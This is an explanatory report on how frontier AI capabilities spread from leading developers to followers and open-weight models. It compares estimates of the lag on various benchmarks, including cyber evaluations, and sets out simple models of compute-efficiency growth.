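# How frontier AI capabilities spread to followers, and where the leading developers go next

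## What does it mean for an AI capability to spread?

An AI capability spreads, or diffuses, when an ability first shown by one company's model later appears in other companies' models. The frontier is the highest level that any model has shown at a given date, and the leaders are the few developers with the most capable models. The followers reach the same level later, often with less computing power, and some of them publish their models for anyone to download. In late 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. The followers include the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the French company Mistral, and Amazon.

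### How developers make and sell a model

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that applies them. Given some text, the program uses the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers can rewrite the program fairly easily, so whoever has the weights has practically the whole model.

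The weights start as random numbers. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. More computation tends to give a better model, and *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) counts this among the best-supported findings in machine learning. Post-training then turns this text predictor into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Post-training can account for most of what is new in a release. Moonshot built its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by giving the earlier Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning for coding,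 3D design, financial research and long tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Running a finished model also takes computation, and using more of it improves the answers because the model can write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it replies. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, wrote 275 million tokens to complete them, compared with about 73 million for the median model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the cost at $26.54 per task. A score therefore describes a model at a certain level of spending, and a newer model can reach the same score for less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol equals the score of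 its older flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task.

Most leading developers sell their best models as closed models. The weights stay on servers that the developer or a licensed partner controls, and customers send in text through an app or an API, a connection that lets other software use the model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 this way, on its paid plans and at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The company can alter the model, block a customer or withdraw the product at any time.

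When a developer releases an open-weight model, it puts the weights on a public site and gives up control of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this step as irreversible: a hosting site can take the file down, which stops many casual users, but copies remain elsewhere, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. The developer can still set licence terms. Moonshot's licence permits free use and modification of K3.1 Pro, but a company that resells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year has to sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Open-weight releases usually disclose less than the term "open source" suggests. Most of their developers keep their training data and methods private, so a rival can run a model the day it appears without knowing how to make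 one. *Instella* (2025) reserves the term "fully open" for the few models whose developers publish their data and methods as well.

### Two meanings of "diffusion"

Writers on AI use the word "diffusion" for two processes that run at different speeds. One is growth in the number of developers that can build a model of a given level. Kembery takes this sense of the term from the researchers Pilz and Heim. The other is adoption, when firms and individuals start to use AI in their work. A bank that buys a subscription to Claude increases adoption but doesn't change Anthropic's lead over its rivals.

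A capability's spread to followers and its use by customers do affect each other. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, said in July 2026 that the use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models suffice for many routine tasks at up to a fiftieth of the cost (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Here a capability reached followers first, and customers then adopted it. But customers may also leave an available capability unused. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) surveyed research papers that examine the inner workings of language models and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied weak models, which scored below 40% on a common test of knowledge. Far better models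 were free to download, but researchers passed them over partly because they are hard to run.

The first meaning is the one that matters for how long a leader's advantage lasts and who could misuse a dangerous ability. Whether a follower has caught up in this sense depends on which ability is measured, since it can match the leader in one field and trail badly in another. When Amazon (2026) tested its own new model against others, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On a test of scientific research work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 35.7 and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2.

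### The stages of spread, and who stands at each in late 2026

A capability tends to spread from one leader to another, then to followers that sell closed models, then to open-weight models so large that only a data centre can run them, and finally to models that fit on a single server or graphics card. At each step, more people can use the capability and fewer can stop them. The table gives examples, using Intelligence Index scores reported by Artificial Analysis and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The score for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from adding two published differences.

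| Stage | Example | Score | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | Anthropic and its licensed partners |
| Second leading company | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | about 62 | OpenAI and its licensed partners |
| Closed follower | Qwen 4 (Alibaba) | no figure | Alibaba, through its API |
| Open weights, data centre | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 47 | Anyone with several servers |
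| Open weights, one server | Ergo (Amazon), compressed | no figure | Anyone with one top-end server |
| Open weights, one graphics card | Qwen 3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 20 | Owners of a good home computer |

The top of the AI rankings changes quickly. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and on 17 November OpenAI's new release moved into second. At this stage, a capability has spread only among a few very rich firms, each of which can still refuse customers.

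A company may occupy several of the lower rows at once. Alibaba sells its large Qwen 4 only through an API but publishes the weights of smaller Qwen models. A model can also move between rows. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its API from 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November, so the model was closed for twelve days. Anyone measuring how far Moonshot trails the leaders has to decide which date to use.

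The open-weight rows differ mostly in how much memory the models need. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 5.6 terabytes at the usual precision of two bytes each. One of Nvidia's new Rubin processors holds 288 gigabytes, so the weights alone would take up twenty of them. The model is a "mixture of experts", so each token passes through only some of the weights, about 104 billion. That saves computation, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones. Engineers can also round the weights to half a byte each, which lowers quality somewhat but shrinks K3.1 Pro to 1.4 terabytes. It would then fit into a single server with eight Rubin processors, though with limited room for serving many users at once. The border between "data centre" and "one server" therefore moves with every generation of hardware.

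Amazon's Ergo is smaller, with 1.1 trillion weights. On Amazon's own held-out tasks, it performs between the previous and current generations of closed models. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* notes that Amazon has not said what hardware Ergo needs. At one byte per weight, the model would occupy four Rubin processors.

Few users of these large models will own such a machine, so most will pay a company to host the model. Amazon hosts Ergo for $1 per million tokens of input and $3 per million of output. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the general point that cheap hosting removes much of the barrier posed by hardware and expertise. Outside hosting also helps the developer. Three days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its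 computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, other companies with spare servers can meet that demand.

The last row contains models like Qwen 3.8-27B. Its 27 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each, which fits in the memory of a good gaming card. Inkling 2 Mini, an American competitor from Thinking Machines Lab, has the same score of 20. The boundary of this row isn't sharp, because hobbyists also run much larger models on their own computers. In March 2026, Willison (2026) collected reports of people running Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on Apple laptops by reading the weights needed for each token from disk. One of them got about 1.7 tokens a second, which is too slow for most work but perhaps acceptable to a patient user who doesn't want a company to see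 what they are doing.

### The path of GPT-4's level, 2023 to 2025

GPT-4 has gone through this whole process, which models at the 2026 frontier have not had time to do. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as a closed model and kept its size and training methods secret. For most of a year, no other company sold anything as good. Google began to sell Gemini Ultra in February 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March. Each company published test results in which its model matched or beat GPT-4 on most measures. Mistral, a follower that also kept its model closed, launched Mistral Large on 26 February and ranked it just behind GPT-4.

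The first open-weight model to clearly match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published on 23 July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4. Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B had come close in April. For each open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. It reports a delay of only 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, which goes back to 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o, an improved successor to GPT-4. The sixteen months measure how long one fixed level of capability took to reach open weights, while the 71 days measure how far Meta was behind the leading closed models on the day of release.

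Llama 3.1 405B needed more than 800 gigabytes of memory at full precision, too much for a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte processors, but Meta supplied a compressed version that fit. In December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3 70B and reported that it performed similarly to the 405B model, which is almost six times as large. A compressed version of the 70B model could run on an expensive laptop. In March 2025, Google released Gemma 3 27B, which could run on a single gaming graphics card. It was rated above Llama 3.1 405B on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

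GPT-4's level of capability took about a year to reach a second leading company, sixteen months to reach open weights and two years to reach a single graphics card. The last date is the least certain. It relies on votes from website users, who favor a pleasant style, and a model with few weights stores fewer facts than a large one, so Gemma 3 is unlikely to have matched GPT-4 in everything. Later levels also seem to have spread faster. *Open-weight models*, a listing by the research institute Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

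The length of the current delay is disputed, with estimates in late 2026 ranging from about three months to nine. Its cause is harder to establish. Meta needed 405 billion weights to reach GPT-4's level in 2024, and eight months later Google managed something comparable with a fifteenth as many, so either the knowledge of how to build such a model had improved, or the later developers were learning from the earlier models, or both. If a competitor will give away the equal of a product within a year or so, its maker has about that long to earn back the cost, unless it finds something to sell that is harder to match or keeps its strongest model to itself. The spread of capabilities also complicates testing for dangerous abilities. When testers examined the closed GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI could still correct it or switch it off, but anyone could alter the comparable models available to download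 from 2024 onwards, and no one could recall them. It is therefore unclear which of these models testers should have examined, and when.

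## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on a scale that combines many tests. Other estimates from that year range from two to ten months. They differ mostly because people measured the gap in different ways, so it helps to work through one calculation before comparing them.

### Calculating a lag

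To calculate a lag, you pick an index, look up the follower's score and find the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the number of days from that model's release to the date you are interested in.

Raschka did this on 3 December 2026, using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index because the firm's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests from one version to the next. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Amazon published Ergo's weights.

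The same calculation can be written in symbols. Let C(t) be the highest score of any closed model released by date t, and O(t) the highest score of any open-weight model. Then:

lag(t) = t − (the earliest date s on which C(s) ≥ O(t))

score gap(t) = C(t) − O(t)

The two quantities change for different reasons. Until a follower releases a better model, O(t) stays the same and the lag grows by one day each day, whatever the leaders do. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November raised the closed record to 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro, but did not add to the lag. The lag falls only when a follower releases a better model, so measuring it on release day makes the followers look closest to the leaders.

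On 23 October, when Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro through its API, the model was 52 days behind Fable 5.1. Its lag could also correctly be given as 64 or 93 days, depending on how it is measured.

Raschka's release-day figures don't follow a steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Ergo's 175 days measure how far behind the American open-weight developers were, not open-weight models in general, since K3.1 Pro was already available and better.

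All of these figures cover only levels that a follower has already reached. Nobody knows yet how long the followers will need to reach 368.

### Epoch AI's four months, or six

Epoch AI measured the gap between the best open-weight model and the frontier for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which statistically combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The gap averaged four months and 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

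A four-month lag seems inconsistent with an 8-point gap. The frontier has risen by about 15 ECI points a year since 2024, so 8 points should take 6.4 months (8 ÷ 15 × 12). Epoch AI likens the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The discrepancy comes mainly from Epoch AI's rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. An ECI score is an estimate that would change slightly with a different selection of benchmark results. Epoch AI therefore uses bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from its results, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculating all the scores. It treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model wins in at least 5% of the samples, so a model can count as caught up even if it loses in the other 95%. Requiring the open-weight model's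 best estimate to be higher than the closed model's raises the average lag to six months, close to the 6.4 from the arithmetic.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, had an ECI score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least 191 days (a little over six months) behind on 28 May, the last day of Epoch AI's window. On that day, it scored 7.8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

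Six months is the fairer figure to compare with Raschka's, since he also takes scores at face value. It is hard to tell whether the lag grew between Epoch AI's two calculations, because one covers almost three years and the other five months, and ECI scores shift when Epoch AI adds new results. For example, OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table, but less than three points below in its May 2026 table.

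### Public and private tests

A developer can read the questions in a public benchmark and adjust its training until its score goes up. Even a developer that doesn't do this may accidentally train on web pages that contain the answers. Private tests are harder to prepare for because the testers keep the questions secret.

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, it reported results about level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated the model that month and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, while DeepSeek selected the ones in its own report.

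V4 Pro did well on the public tests in CAISI's set. It solved 97% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 100% for GPT-5.5, and 74% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test of software repair, compared with 81%. It was further behind on PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, where it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the mostly private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

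Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. CAISI's collection of difficult hacking puzzles is public, yet V4 Pro solved only 32% of them, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. On the public tests where V4 Pro came close, most recent models score near the maximum, so those tests would show little difference in ability even if nobody had tuned a model to them.

CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu AI (Z.ai) released in June 2026. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it did much worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In 2025, CAISI had also placed DeepSeek's models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking behind the leading American models.

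Across a wider set of benchmarks, open-weight models also trail closed models by longer on private tests than on public ones. This lag is the number of months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given score, measured at steps of about five percentage points. By mid-2026, it was roughly 8 to 10 months on eight benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on nine public ones.

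Private tests can exaggerate the lag too. Testers who want to protect their questions often avoid the developer's own service and run open-weight models through other hosting companies, some of which serve slightly faulty versions. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped its scores. Many testers also try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early result. CAISI dealt with the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on cloud servers it set up itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. A technical fault is therefore unlikely to explain its estimate of eight months, although the estimate still depends on which abilities CAISI chose to test.

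### Which abilities, and which period?

Any single figure for the lag in "AI capability" is an average, because some abilities spread faster than others. When Epoch AI tested whether models could reason about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind the leaders, compared with its general average of four months. The two figures may use different criteria for catching up.

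Several estimates cover cybersecurity specifically. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which uses two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that require deep expertise, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second, a model has to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines through a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

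AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two results. AISI gives less weight to the network attacks because it has fewer of them. A model that gets stuck in one may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to keep a long plan going. CAISI, using different benchmarks, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, so the four-month figure has independent support. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

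In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Its cyber index, described in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The larger figure may partly reflect this choice of tests. It may also reflect the large jumps that AISI saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that it could not predict from its own figures whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

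There is less evidence on Kimi K3. CAISI estimated its cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks and gave it a wider margin of error than the other models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the result as consistent with AISI's figure of four to seven months, but it is hard to distinguish four months from seven with so few tasks.

Benchmarks also go out of date. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using the same tests for every year, because people design benchmarks to separate the models of their time and lose interest once most models pass. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and use different benchmarks for each. In their account, a leading company starts each era by jumping ahead with a new method, and the others then work out what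 it did. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long to catch up with the first closed model as they had in the era before.

Followers' lag behind the current leaders could still be constant or growing despite this result, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match the model that opened an era, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. Three eras also provide only two comparisons, and the halving might not appear with different era boundaries.

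The main estimates are as follows.

| Who measured | Published | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open-weight models on the ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months with statistical ties, 6 without |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 months |
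| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, as reported by Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Some of these compare open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons have produced similar results since mid-2024 because most of the best open-weight models have been Chinese. The results could diverge if Alibaba keeps selling its largest models only through an API, or if Amazon overtakes Moonshot.

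Three to eight months seems a reasonable general estimate of the lag in late 2026. The low end applies to the best open-weight model soon after its release, on broad and mostly public tests, and the high end applies to harder or private tests. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag for Chinese models could be nine months if restrictions on chips and distillation remain effective.

### Why a small score gap can hide a long lag

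In October 2026, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap between Chinese and American models at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. However, Epoch AI estimated in the same month as the Mint report that the best open-weight model was half a year behind in cybersecurity.

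One difficulty is that a percentage gap depends on the scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, 8% below Claude Fable 5.2's 368. Tom's Hardware reported Intelligence Index scores of 47 and 65 for the same two models, a gap of 28%. Artificial Analysis produces both indexes, and the two comparisons date from within a week of each other. The firm had recently added tests to the Intelligence Index, including one of how often a model makes things up, and Chinese models do somewhat worse on them.

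A test that is too easy also squeezes the scores together. CAISI's method shows by how much. It borrows a technique from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about fourteen times DeepSeek's.

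On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time, a lead of 43 percentage points. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99.8% of the time, a lead of less than three points. The difference in the models' ability is the same in both cases. As the leaders approach full marks on a benchmark, followers close the score gap almost automatically, even if the lag doesn't change.

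The lag can also mislead, because the frontier rises in steps. If a leader's new model scores far above its last one, a follower that scores just below the old record is compared with a much earlier model than one that scores just above it, so a one-point difference can add several months to the lag. Epoch AI partly smooths this out by averaging over many days.

Impressions of how far China trails the US changed quickly after Kimi K3 launched in July 2026. Before then, American companies and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 then beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison of web-page coding, and Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that it had fallen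 to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people have kept describing China as catching up during a year in which evaluations consistently placed its models behind.

These numbers don't fully cover models that the leaders have not released. CAISI obtained access to one such model, Mythos Preview, and ran it on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from software flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21, GPT-5.5 scored 41, and Mythos Preview scored 57. Counting the unreleased model almost doubles the gap, from about 19 points to 36. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that the leaders may have reached a given level earlier in private, so the true lag is probably longer than the lag between public releases.

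### What it takes to run the followers' best models

A lag of three months applies to someone who can run the best open-weight model properly. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200 and B200 processors, which are among the most powerful available. A standard server holds eight H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or about 1.13 terabytes. At one byte per weight, Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights would fill almost all of that, leaving very little working memory for keeping track of a long task. Kimi K3.1 Pro wouldn't fit even at half a byte per weight.

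Mild compression seems to do little damage. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 with one byte per weight instead of two, apparently the same version Z.ai serves to customers, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. But these tests consist of short questions that GLM-5.2 nearly always answers correctly. Small errors might matter more in a task with hundreds of steps, where one bad decision can spoil the rest. Rounding weights to half a byte removes more information, and the effect on performance varies from model to model, partly because some developers train their models to tolerate the rounding.

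Most users can avoid the problem by renting. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The price of one Opus run would cover about seventy runs of V4 Pro. V4 Pro did worse on this test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was new. But for tasks where a success is easy to recognise, many cheap attempts can make up for some of the difference, and a lag calculated from scores alone doesn't account for this.

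People limited to a single graphics card are much further behind. On the Intelligence Index, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, which can run on a home computer, scores 27 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, which needs a data centre. K3.1 Pro is in turn 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that such small models match the frontier within a year, which suggests that their users are up to twelve months behind, though the finding predates most of the models discussed here.

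## Why is a capability cheaper to reach the second time?

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year, so a follower can often match a leader's older model for a fraction of what the leader spent. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early example from image recognition. Training a program to label ImageNet photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Similarly, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

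A capability costs less to reach the second time because newer chips perform more arithmetic operations per dollar, and because better methods and data reduce the number of operations a developer needs. A model's training compute is the number of operations used to train it, measured in FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute.

### The access effect and the performance effect

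Pilz and colleagues describe both causes in one model. A developer invests i dollars, which buy b operations, and the operations produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h stands for hardware and f_a for algorithms. As both functions rise over time, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A fixed amount of money also buys higher performance (the performance effect).

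If a large company, a medium-sized one and a hobbyist each have a constant budget, the large company will be the first to reach a new capability as efficiency improves. The medium-sized company will reach it later and the hobbyist later still, but by then the large company will have moved on to something better. A capability can therefore spread to everyone without the leader losing its lead. The exception is a task with a ceiling on performance, such as reading handwritten digits. Programs have done this with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain and anyone can catch up.

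DeepSeek's models illustrate the performance effect. In Epoch AI's table, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 142.2 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that December, scored 146.5 with almost the same training compute, 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from new methods and developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. The leaders' budgets have grown much faster than other developers'. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, over twenty times as much as GPT-3. Leaders also now keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but not those of GPT-4. Both changes help the leaders, but open-weight releases help followers because they give a capability to people who could never have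 paid to train the model.

### How long a follower has to wait

Pilz and colleagues don't put numbers on their curves, but the access effect gives a simple formula for the lag if efficiency grows at a constant rate. Suppose a leader reaches a capability with C operations and efficiency then grows g-fold a year. After t years, the same capability takes C / g^t operations. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute can afford C / R operations, so it catches up after T years, when

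C / g^T = C / R, which gives T = ln R / ln g

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait 25 months to match the leader if efficiency tripled every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains nearly the same calculation for hardware, in which a model that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later.

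The follower's compute may also grow. If it grows h-fold a year, the two rates multiply and the wait becomes T = ln R / ln(gh). The table shows the wait in months. In the last column, the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and doubles it every year.

| Efficiency growth per year (g) | A third of the compute | A tenth | A hundredth | A tenth, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
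| 3-fold | 12 | 25 | 50 | 15 |
| 6-fold | 7 | 15 | 31 | 11 |
| 16-fold | 5 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| 60-fold | 3 | 7 | 13 | 6 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. If efficiency triples every year, halving a follower's compute, for example by restricting its supply of chips, adds about eight months to the wait. If efficiency grows 60-fold every year, it adds about two months.

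The formula also works when the leader's compute is growing, as long as the follower's grows equally fast and R compares the two on the same day. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year over the past decade. If both grew at that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would stay 11 months behind with g = 3 and 9 months behind with g = 6. If the leader's compute grew faster than the follower's, R would rise and so would the lag.

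R can also compare budgets in dollars, in which case cheaper hardware counts too. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, operations per dollar improve about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a tripling of algorithmic efficiency, this shortens the 25-month wait to 20 months.

### How fast does efficiency grow?

The traditional estimate of g is 3, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), but it is now mainly of historical interest. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) points out that the estimate relies on data ending in 2023 and focuses on pre-training, so it misses gains from newer kinds of post-training, such as teaching models to reason at length.

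In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) published a new estimate of sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper that describes the method behind the ECI. They combined 1,324 benchmark scores into one capability score C for each of 179 models and related it to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The number k is how much a model gains from extra compute when its developer changes nothing else, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Meta trained its Llama models in several sizes with the same methods, so Ho and colleagues could estimate k from three generations of them. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed C fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

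This result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20, which implies that efficiency grows fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12, which implies twentyfold. Estimating k from all developers' models together gives about threefold. Ho and colleagues think this is too low, because later models have had both more compute and better methods, so the estimate counts some of the benefit of better methods as a benefit of compute.

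The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls, which it calls catch-up progress. It used Epoch AI's compute figures and Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index scores for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any model before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average that gives more weight to the lines MIRI trusts most.

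Catch-up progress is more relevant to a follower. Ho and colleagues' main estimate tracks the most capable models, whose developers have to work out how to reach a new level of capability. MIRI tracks the cheapest models that reach an existing level, whose developers can use shortcuts the first developer didn't have, including training on the first model's outputs. Ho and colleagues' estimate also rises, from sixfold to ninefold, when they track the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones.

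MIRI's figures may be too high, though. Developers have become better at tuning models to popular benchmarks, which looks like a gain in efficiency. The compute figures for closed models are also uncertain, and overestimating the compute used by the first model to reach a capability level makes the later decline look steeper. According to one reply in the LessWrong discussion of the full post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the decline is still 16- to 26-fold a year at several levels that don't involve the doubtful models, such as xAI's Grok. MIRI forecast a 20-fold decline for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

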